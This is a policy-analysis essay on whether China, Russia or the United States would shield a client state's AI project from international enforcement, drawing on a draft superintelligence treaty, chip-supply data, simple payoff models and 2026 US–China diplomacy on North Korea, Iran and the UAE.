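The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those that use more than 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory to the data centre. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus.

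Under Article I of the AI treaty, each member "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to prevent superintelligence in states outside the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires less, since its first article only forbids nuclear powers from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. A patron that joined the AI treaty would give up its freedom to shield a client. The articles on governance, chip transfers, disputes and enforcement do not mention states under a member's protection or make an exception for them.

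China's veto would protect a client that joined the treaty against some measures but not others:

- **Inspections.** The Council must approve a surprise inspection by consensus, so China could block one.
- **Penalties.** The Council must also agree that a member has broken the rules before it can call for sanctions.
- **Attacks.** Any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may sabotage or bomb it as a last resort, without a vote. The others promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards.

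China could therefore keep inspectors out of North Korea but could not use its veto to stop an American strike. Snapback limited the veto in a similar way, though it only restored sanctions. The review would offer China little protection, because the United States could block any finding against itself. China would have good reason to reject these terms.

Article XII addresses some of a patron's fears by forbidding members to use an attack as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory, and by banning permanent occupation. But China would have the same reasons to doubt this promise as it would an American pledge to stay south of the 38th parallel. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

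### Would shared danger be enough?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a treaty against superintelligence would probably need little enforcement, because a race could start a war, produce a system nobody controls, or give whoever runs the winning system too much power at home. A state that understood these dangers would want to hold back as long as its rival did.

In their example, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *t* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10t on average, and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or t + 1. A state should therefore hold back if

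10t > t + 1,

which means that t must be above one ninth, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even a weak inspection system could give each side enough confidence.

The model has only two players, and neither is a client state. Katzke and Futerman assume that only well-resourced states could build the first superintelligence, and their discussion of enforcement does not consider a third state that a rival protects. Such a state might value restraint much less. If Kim Jong Un expected the United States to threaten him whatever he did, mutual restraint might be worth only 1 to him and an AI project 2. He would then pursue the project even if he were certain that every other state was holding back.

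Katzke and Futerman also leave narrower systems, such as AI for hacking or designing bioweapons, to separate agreements, because they doubt that one treaty could control all AI. A client state is more likely to be able to build or run one of these systems than a superintelligence, so their optimism does not apply to the most likely case.

### How much hardware a client would need

Scher and colleagues would let anyone own up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without monitoring. They calculate that 16 chips would take about two years to reach the prohibited amount of training. The table extends their figures to larger groups of chips, assuming the same efficiency and mid-2025 prices.

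| H100 chips | Approximate cost | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations | Could outsiders find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 2 years | Probably not easily |
| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | Probably not easily |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | Probably |

North Korea could afford 1,000 chips if someone would sell them, since they would cost about a fifteenth of the value of its recorded exports in 2025. The chips would use roughly 1.3 megawatts of electricity, little enough to hide in an ordinary factory.

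Crossing the limit would not produce a superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and the largest training runs of 2025 took more than a hundred times as much. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, 37 chips could do the work of 1,000. Because methods keep improving, they would also restrict research, which would be much harder to police in a closed country such as North Korea.

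A client could also avoid most of the training by downloading a model that someone else has released. It would still need chips to run the model, but usually far fewer than training required.

### Who could supply North Korea and Iran

A few companies control the supply of the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on these processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Other important toolmakers, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, are American. The United States already bans the sale of advanced chips to North Korea and Iran, so both countries would have to smuggle them or find another source.

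China is the only patron that could be a steady source of AI chips, because it has a growing chip industry. Russia makes no comparable chips and has to import them, so it could pass some on to a client but couldn't easily replace them.

By 2025, most of what companies and governments had disclosed about AI in North Korea and Iran concerned existing tools. In 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to both governments had used OpenAI's models to research targets and write deceptive messages. In 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used its model Claude to win and keep remote jobs at foreign companies. That year Kim watched tests of attack drones that state media said were equipped with AI, and he later called the technology a top priority. Iran unveiled a prototype national AI platform in March 2025. These disclosures do not show that either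 country was training a leading model, but both governments clearly wanted the technology.

China may soon have a new legal means of refusing AI technology to client states. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, so Beijing should be able to see who is seeking which technologies.

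The draft would cover a Chinese company that installed a restricted model in Iran. It would not cover Iranians who used the same model through a website or app, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The controls would therefore let Beijing withhold some AI from a client, but Beijing would decide when to do so.

### The SMIC accusation

In March 2026, a month into the war with Iran, American officials accused China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, of helping Iran's military. *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military* (Holland and Alper, 2026) cites two senior officials who said SMIC had begun sending chipmaking tools about a year earlier. One said that there was "no reason to believe that any of this has stopped" and that the work had almost certainly included technical training.

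China denied that the chipmaker SMIC was supplying Iran. On 27 March a foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the situation, Daily Times reported. The ministry also accused the media of publishing "false information" (The Star, *China blasts 'false' news after report says chipmaker SMIC supplying Iran*, 2026). The defence ministry used the same phrase two weeks later (Jiang, *China dismisses claims of support to Iran's military as 'false information'*, 2026).

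The two officials were anonymous, and their government was fighting Iran and trying to hold back China's chip industry. They did not say what kind of chips the tools could make, only that Iran could use them for any electronics that need chips. Drones and missiles can use older chips that would be almost useless for training AI, so the accusation is poor evidence of an Iranian AI project.

Scher and colleagues worry more about chipmaking equipment than about chips, because chips become outdated in a few years while a factory can keep making new ones. Their proposed treaty would normally forbid members to send AI chipmaking equipment to non-members, and any transfer between members would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing. But the treaty defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or better, so tools for making older chips could fall outside these rules.

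The United States has since tried to cut off Iran's technology supplies on its own. On 24 August it announced that foreign companies dealing with Iran's technology sector could face sanctions, and it blacklisted a procurement network linked to China and Hong Kong, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Enabling Iran* (2026). Donald Trump wrote in July that Xi Jinping's promise not to arm Iran also applied to Chinese companies, but the promise does not obviously cover chipmaking tools.

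### What the patron gives up at each step

The mildest form of joint action is sharing intelligence. China and Russia carry North Korea's internet traffic and see much of its trade, so they may notice an AI project before anyone else. Telling Washington would reduce Kim's trust in them and might expose their own companies or details of Russia's arms purchases. Both countries have blocked monitoring that required less of them than this. Russia ended the UN expert panel on North Korea, and both vetoed the renewal of the panel on Iran. The draft treaty encourages members to help detect projects in outside states but does not oblige them to.

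Withholding chips would cost China little money, since North Korea accounts for such a small part of its trade. It would also barely endanger Kim's government, which does not need AI chips to stay in power. In the pressure condition, q would be close to zero, so fear of a collapse or of refugees would be a poor reason to refuse. But China would give up some influence over a client that wanted the chips, and it might have to let foreigners track its own chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that report their location and stop working if someone moves them to a forbidden country. Beijing might see this as a way for Washington to disable Chinese computers.

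Cloud access is harder to control, because a client can rent computing power in another country without importing chips. The draft treaty would let outsiders rent it in member states under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues say members could ban this. China would have to make its cloud companies check who their customers really were, including those using front companies. China would also lose some business and have to let inspectors into its data centres.

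Broad sanctions would require much more of a patron. It would lose trade immediately and take on the risks described earlier, including the client collapsing or turning to the other patron. A ban on computing equipment alone would avoid most of this, so the patron could reasonably insist on trying that first.

If sanctions failed, the great powers might turn to sabotage. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli creation, damaged Iranian centrifuges without killing anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar progression for AI, from spying and secretly spoiling a training run to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling. A patron would have to tolerate attacks on its client, and perhaps supply information that made them work. But if the client rented chips in a Chinese data centre, an American attack on them would be an attack on China, so only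 Beijing could safely switch them off.

Force is the last resort, and this is where Iran and North Korea differ most. Neither China nor Russia fought for Iran when the United States and Israel bombed it. Both would have to set aside defence treaties to accept a strike on North Korea, and China would also risk a nuclear war and American troops on its border. A strike on a data centre might not need troops, but Kim could not be sure that the attack would stop there. China would therefore be less likely to accept force against North Korea than any other measure, even if it agreed that the AI project was dangerous.

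### Talks in 2026

The United States and China began talking about AI risks in 2026. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the subject and set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese statement keeps "AI".

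Neither passage mentions AI in other countries. Yet at the same summit the two sides took a common position on Iran's nuclear programme, so they were willing to discuss a third state's weapons. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the new channel (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If a Chinese company discovered that North Koreans were renting its chips, for instance, Beijing might not consider that an incident to report.

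Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China. They agreed to set minimum safety rules for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

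These steps resemble the early stages that Scher and colleagues imagine, in which the two powers set up communication channels and issue joint declarations before accepting inspections or limits. China's record on North Korea and Iran suggests that it might resist enforcement against a client, but moving further would require Washington to change its position. In Shenzhen in late 2026, Trump opposed global AI regulation while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

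Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's list of subjects did not include action against states that stay outside the compact. North Korea and Iran are not in the G20, but Russia, a patron of both, is a member. The compact could therefore include Russia, which the talks between Washington and Beijing leave out.

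## Would a patron shield a client's AI project?

China and Russia have shielded North Korea and Iran from pressure when something else mattered more to them than disarmament. A patron might shield a client-state AI project, meaning an attempt by a client to build or run AI that other powers consider dangerous, for the same reason. The argument by analogy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The patron fears its client's AI less than its rivals do.
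2. The measures needed to stop the project would hurt something in the client that the patron values more.
3. The patron can block those measures or undercut them.
4. Therefore joint action stops at what the patron will tolerate.

Even if all the premises are true, joint action might still succeed, because the patron might accept sanctions strong enough to stop the project. In 2017 China accepted a ban on most North Korean exports, and Kim Jong Un kept his weapons. But if a client needed thousands of advanced chips for an AI project, a ban on those chips might be enough, even if the patron accepted no other sanctions. The conclusion also doesn't cover what a rival might do on its own. The United States and Israel bombed Iran without Chinese or Russian consent.

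### Would the patron be less afraid?

An AI system that escaped its developers' control in Pyongyang could harm China as easily as the United States, but a patron would act on that danger only if it believed the danger was real.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing control of the client's AI would do the patron 100 points of harm, and that the project otherwise brings the patron 2 points of benefit by making trouble for a rival. If the patron sees a 12 percent chance of losing control, its gain from stopping the project, N, is 12 − 2 = 10. At 2 percent, N is zero, and the patron would give up nothing to stop the project. At 1 percent, N is −1, and the patron would rather the project continued. Two governments with identical intelligence about the project could therefore disagree about whether it should stop, because they estimate the risk differently.

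The talks on superintelligence between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen do not show how likely Beijing would think a loss of control is, since a leader can discuss a danger without expecting it to happen.

There is better evidence that patrons can gain from a client's AI. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* describes how Iran used AI in the first half of 2026. State-linked hackers used it to write malicious code and to pose as people their targets might trust. Iranian diplomats' social media accounts posted AI-generated memes mocking American leaders, and the accounts drew nearly a billion views in 50 days. Chinese and Russian networks spread some pro-Iranian fakes, including an image of an American tanker aircraft that Iraqi fighters had supposedly shot down. A network linked to China also made its own AI content attacking the legitimacy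 of the American strikes.

North Korea's hackers also aim mostly at the West. Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports Google's finding that a suspected North Korean group had attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Beijing and Moscow have little reason of their own to object to such attacks.

The patrons' gain is probably modest, though. Recorded Future concluded that AI made Iran's existing methods faster and cheaper but did not give it fundamentally new ones, and that Iran owed its main military successes to older tactics with missiles, drones and small boats. A patron could welcome a client's hacking tools and still fear a much larger AI project. The premise that patrons are less afraid than their rivals is therefore plausible for the AI that North Korea and Iran use now. Whether it holds for a system that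 might be uncontrollable depends on whether the patron takes that possibility seriously.

### What the patron would lose

Withholding chips starves nobody, so a patron's other losses matter more than they did in the original pressure condition. Let *K* be the commerce it would lose and *A* the alignment it would lose, meaning the client's willingness to side with it against its rivals. (K stood for the cost of rescuing a client in the discussion of the Iran war. Here it replaces T, the trade loss.) Joint action pays for the patron only if

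**pN > qC + K + A.**

Here *p* is the chance that the measure stops the project, while *q* and *C* still refer to the collapse of the client's government. Suppose *p* is 0.6, *N* is 10, *q* is 0.001 and *C* is 50. The left side is 6 and the collapse term is 0.05, so the patron should agree if *K* and *A* total less than 5.95. If the patron thought a collapse was ten times as bad, the collapse term would still be only 0.5.

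The table compares this with other measures, keeping N at 10 and C at 50. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Measure | p | q | pN | qC | Most the patron would give up in K + A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips from a large project | 0.60 | 0.001 | 6.0 | 0.05 | 5.95 |
| Withholding chips from a small project | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cutting food and fuel | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Nothing; it refuses |
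| Sabotaging a data centre | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Air strikes | 0.70 | 0.20 | 7.0 | 10.0 | Nothing; it refuses |

If rivals propose force, fear of a collapse again becomes a strong reason for the patron to refuse. That fear might also make the patron wary of milder steps if it expects them to lead to force, as China and Russia saw happen in Libya in 2011. Suppose the patron thinks a chip ban has a 10 percent chance of ending in air strikes. That adds 0.02 to q and raises the collapse term from 0.05 to 1.05. In this example the patron would still have a good reason to withhold chips, but it might want a promise that nobody would bomb the client afterwards.

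Whether a patron withholds chips therefore depends mostly on K and A, and A depends on whether the client can find another supplier. Great powers already compete to provide AI infrastructure. After Bloomberg reported that the Chinese company Huawei was bidding to build Egypt's data centre, Washington made a rival offer (Lee 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*). Nobody has accused Egypt of a dangerous AI project, but a patron that refused chips to a country like Egypt would expect its rival to supply them.

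If the rival would replace the chips, withholding them might have only a 10 percent chance (p) of stopping the project, and the patron might lose 4 points of alignment (A). With K at 1, the patron compares a gain of 1 with a loss of 5.05 and refuses to withhold them. If the rival withholds chips too, p might be 0.6 again and A only 0.5, because the client has no other supplier. The patron then compares 6 with 1.55 and agrees to withhold them. China and Russia each face much the same dilemma over supplying North Korea, and a believable promise from the other could resolve it.

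### When the patron supplies the chips

A Security Council veto matters less for chip export controls than for UN sanctions, because the United States can ban chip sales under its own law and ask its allies to do the same. Monitoring can also continue without the Council. Eleven governments set up a team to replace the UN's North Korea panel, and the team's second report was about North Korean hackers and overseas IT workers, according to a statement published by the UK government.

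A patron can still undercut these measures by becoming the client's supplier, which makes it a participant in the project and gives it more control. It can refuse replacement chips, call its engineers home or demand access to the site, much as Russia used its fuel contract to get Iran to return spent fuel from Bushehr. It may also know more than its rivals about what the client is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, which outsiders can sometimes see, are poor guides to a project's progress.

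But a government may not know what companies on its territory are selling. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that a Chinese centre on an American blacklist was still obtaining American AI hardware. If the United States cannot keep its chips out of a centre it has blacklisted, it would struggle to trace a resale from China to North Korea. The Chinese government might also miss the resale, or choose not to investigate.

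The supplier also gets more of the blame. In May 2026 the US State Department promised to "hold China-based entities accountable for their support to Iran", according to Arab Times' *US sanctions China-linked firms over military satellite imagery aiding Iran* (2026). One of the sanctioned companies, MizarVision, uses AI to track American forces in commercial satellite images. A person familiar with the company told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it analyses publicly available Western images and has no real-time access to American sources.

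Liu reports in *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* that MizarVision treated the sanctions as a badge of honour when recruiting staff. Threatening something the supplier needs works better. That same month, China's big state banks, which need dollars, paused new loans to sanctioned refineries, even as Beijing publicly defied the sanctions.

Fear of blame could lead a patron that supplied a project's chips either to stop the project or to hide its own role. If a North Korean system running on Chinese chips shut down American hospitals, Beijing could hardly dismiss it as North Korea's internal affair, which gives Beijing a reason to stop the project early. But if Beijing joined a public investigation, it might have to admit where the chips came from. I expect a patron in this position would rather cut off the project quietly than cooperate openly, and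 Washington might not be able to tell that it had acted.

### North Korea with chips obtained through China

Imagine that a North Korean institute has acquired several thousand advanced chips from Chinese traders and Washington asks Beijing to cut it off.

This would go far beyond anything North Korea has shown so far. In October 2026 it exhibited what appears to be its first AI chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, which answers questions on science and technology and tells users not to ask about politics. *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (Dunya News, 2026) reports an analysis by the website 38 North, which thought the chatbot was more likely to be based on an American or Chinese *open-weight* model (one anybody can download) than on a model developed entirely in North Korea. 38 North also noted that the country lacks large data centres.

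A chip ban would do little to stop work on this scale. Kim Min-jung, a South Korean researcher quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026), said that a few older chips are enough to adapt a downloaded model. According to a summary by the Human Rights Foundation, her institute found that North Korea had probably developed working facial recognition, speech synthesis and visual tracking. Most of the hardware dated from 2016 to 2018 or was second-hand and smuggled. Work of this kind corresponds to the small project in the table, where p is 0.05 and the patron would give up almost nothing to stop it.

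A project that needed thousands of new chips would be much easier to stop, because Russia could not easily replace the chips China withheld. Moscow mainly offers training. North Korea was already sending AI students and researchers to Russia in 2025, according to The Moscow Times (2025), and Sokolin (2026) reports that the two countries' education chiefs agreed in October 2026 to expand AI exchanges. China would therefore risk less by withholding chips than by withholding oil, which Russia could partly replace. Kim could still punish Beijing by moving closer to Moscow on other matters.

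China's record on research is less encouraging. In November 2016 it voted for a UN resolution that banned most scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023 that might involve AI, roughly 70 of them with Chinese co-authors. Some of this work may have begun before the ban, and 38 North saw no sign of direct military use. But many of the co-authors worked at Chinese universities, where Beijing could have stopped such work and lost almost nothing. Beijing may have thought the research harmless, in which case N was close to zero, or it may not have cared about the ban.

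Technology can also help Beijing win Kim back from Moscow. *North Korean film delegation tours Chinese company known for AI videos, agents* (Hou, 2026) describes an October visit to a company in Hunan province, where the North Koreans expressed a "clear intention to cooperate". Film-making tools are not dangerous in themselves, but they are something Beijing can offer Kim. China would therefore probably resist a ban on all AI cooperation more than a ban on large shipments of chips.

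If China believed that a large North Korean AI project could escape control, it would probably cut off the chips. It would be much less likely to let Americans check that it had done so. China's fear of regime collapse would matter only if Washington then wanted to sabotage or bomb the site.

### Iran with Chinese or Russian equipment

Iran wants to be among the world's top ten AI powers by 2032, but has little money for it. The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025) reports that officials initially spoke of investing $20 billion, but the government had earmarked only $115 million. Iranian buyers were paying three times the world price for smuggled chips. At three times mid-2025 prices, the whole $115 million would buy about 1,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. That many chips would be enough to cross the training limit in the draft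 AI treaty within a fortnight, but far too few to compete with the leading developers. Frequent power cuts would slow the work further.

A patron that sold Iran chips at the normal price would therefore triple the number Iran could afford. The war may also have made Iran more dependent on its patrons for imports. Many of the foreign parts for Iran's arms industry used to arrive through the United Arab Emirates (UAE). CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution* predicts that this route will close and that Iran will turn to Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China. If so, Beijing and Moscow will have more control over what reaches Iran and will find it harder to blame middlemen.

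Some AI equipment helps keep Iran's government in power. Iranian security agencies have used FindFace, a Russian facial recognition system, since 2019, according to leaked company records that Recorded Future cites. They have also bought surveillance cameras from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Tiandy. Recorded Future thinks AI surveillance probably helped the government crush the January 2026 protests, although an internet blackout hid much of what happened.

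A ban on all AI equipment could then make a successful uprising more likely, so q would no longer be close to zero. If q rose to 0.02, the collapse term would be 1 instead of 0.05. China and Russia would then have a reason to reject the ban for the sake of regime stability, and companies that wanted to keep selling cameras would agree with them. Rivals who cared only about dangerous AI could avoid this problem by asking for a ban that covered large groups of chips but not surveillance equipment, although they would have to accept the use of that equipment against protesters.

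The two patrons would also judge an Iranian project differently. Russia gains when Iranian weapons tie down American forces. In June 2025 Ukraine recovered an improved version of Iran's Shahed drone that Russia had fired. It carried an Nvidia processor that let it recognise targets by itself. Recorded Future found no confirmation that Iran had used this version in 2026, but considered it plausible that Russia had supplied Iran with drones of this kind. For AI that improves Iranian drones, Russia's N is probably negative while the war in Ukraine lasts, so Russia would not help stop the work even if it had to give up nothing to do so.

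China has more to lose from Iranian attacks on Gulf shipping and oil. It would lose little commerce by refusing to sell Iran chips, and Iran could not easily retaliate by changing sides while fighting the United States. China should therefore be willing to withhold chips from a project it considered dangerous.

The nuclear dispute suggests how such an agreement might disappoint Washington. Steptoe (2026) reports that, after Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the United States said they had agreed that Iran could not have nuclear weapons, but that the two countries were still arguing over sanctions. They could just as easily agree that Iran should not build dangerous AI, and then argue about which chips were dangerous and who had sold them.

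### A Gulf state with American chips

In the remaining case, Washington is the patron. Beijing might decide that an AI project in the UAE, running on American chips, could escape control or give the United States a decisive military advantage, and ask Washington to shut it down. The UAE is richer and more independent than North Korea, but it could not easily replace American chips or American military protection.

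Washington has used chips to reward the UAE and bind it more closely to the United States. Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Washington let the Emirati company G42 buy unlimited numbers of the most advanced processors, on condition that G42 become American within nine months. The Russian trade site ServerNews cites a Wall Street Journal report that the approval came after the UAE had actively helped the American military campaign in the region. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington's Gulf strategy* (2026) describes the Gulf states as partners in building the physical infrastructure for AI, no longer only as sources of oil and sites for bases.

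The UAE could also turn to China. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) notes that Huawei, Alibaba and other Chinese companies have spent nearly a decade building data centres and telecom networks in the Gulf, and that cheap Chinese models now offer an alternative to American ones. If Washington shut down the project, it would lose a large customer and might push the UAE towards America's main rival.

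Suppose stopping the chips would have a 90 percent chance of ending the project, but Washington trusts its own companies to run it safely and so puts N at 1. If K is 4 and A is 3, Washington compares 0.9 with 7 and refuses to stop the chips, even though doing so would not threaten the Emirati government. Washington would probably reply that American ownership keeps the project safe. Beijing would have about as much reason to accept that as Washington has to accept Chinese assurances about North Korea.

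A patron that controls its client's AI may honestly believe the AI is safe, but a rival has reason to fear it because the patron controls it. Washington could make the same choice about an ally's AI that it made about Pakistan's bomb in the 1980s, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Beijing and Moscow.

China might not want the UAE's project closed, since Chinese companies might prefer to be its customers. Mattone reports that critics worry the UAE's new computing power could end up rented to Beijing.

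Force has already changed one AI project in the Gulf, without any agreement between the great powers. The UAE was planning a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, one of the largest outside the United States, when Iran named it as a target. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the UAE is now revising the plan because of the war. It will replace the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). These sites will be harder to bomb, but probably also harder for inspectors to monitor. Threatening a client's AI project without its patron's consent could therefore make a later agreement harder to verify.

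### Optimists and pessimists

Optimists can argue that a patron that had stopped pursuing superintelligence would not want a client to make that sacrifice pointless by pursuing it instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. They expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to permitted AI, and by using sanctions where necessary. The coalition could suppress AI projects in any states that still refused to join.

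If Washington and Beijing both held back for fear of losing control, their priorities would mostly converge. N would be high for both, and neither would lose much by withholding chips. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar when they pressed their own allies not to acquire nuclear weapons. But Scher and colleagues are describing a coalition that is already "very ASI-concerned" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They assume that the patron shares its rivals' fear, which contradicts the argument by analogy. Their forecast is reasonable for a Beijing that has already accepted strict limits on itself, but much less informative about one that has not.

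In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to join AI controls only to the extent that its leaders think doing so will give them an advantage over the United States. They argue that inspectors could not verify compliance with a treaty, because the same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They want the United States to deny advanced technology to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea without waiting for any agreement.

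Their historical examples are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union, which broke limits on their own weapons. Restraining a client is different, and Moscow did cooperate with Washington on that for decades. China could also gain by stopping a client's project that endangered China. Denying China chips would leave it fewer to pass on to clients, but would also give it less reason to enforce American rules against them.

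The sanctions record gives pessimists stronger evidence. China and Russia vetoed the renewal of the Iran panel, even though renewing it would hardly have endangered Iran's government. A patron may therefore reject a measure that imposes little burden and carries almost no risk of collapse if it sees too little benefit. Optimists need evidence that chip bans impose little burden and that Beijing sees a benefit in them.

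Joint statements cannot show whether a patron would shield a client's AI project, because both sides of the argument would expect them. A Chinese refusal to sell chips to North Korea would also prove little while China itself is short of advanced chips. Better evidence would be Beijing prosecuting a company for sending AI hardware to a client when no American sanctions threatened Chinese banks, or using the export controls it proposed in October to refuse a client what it sold to other countries. A Chinese warning to Washington about a client's project that American intelligence had missed would be even stronger evidence. For the Gulf, the equivalent would be Washington limiting an ally's project because Beijing had asked.

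China's treatment of its own developers would help show whether it was shielding a client's AI project because it doubted the danger or because it put other priorities first. If it imposed costly limits on its developers for fear of losing control of their systems, it would show that it took the danger seriously, and optimists would expect it to restrain North Korea and Iran too. If it then let a client continue with the same kind of system, disbelief in the danger would be a poor explanation, and pessimists would have their best evidence that a patron can fear an AI project and still shield it.
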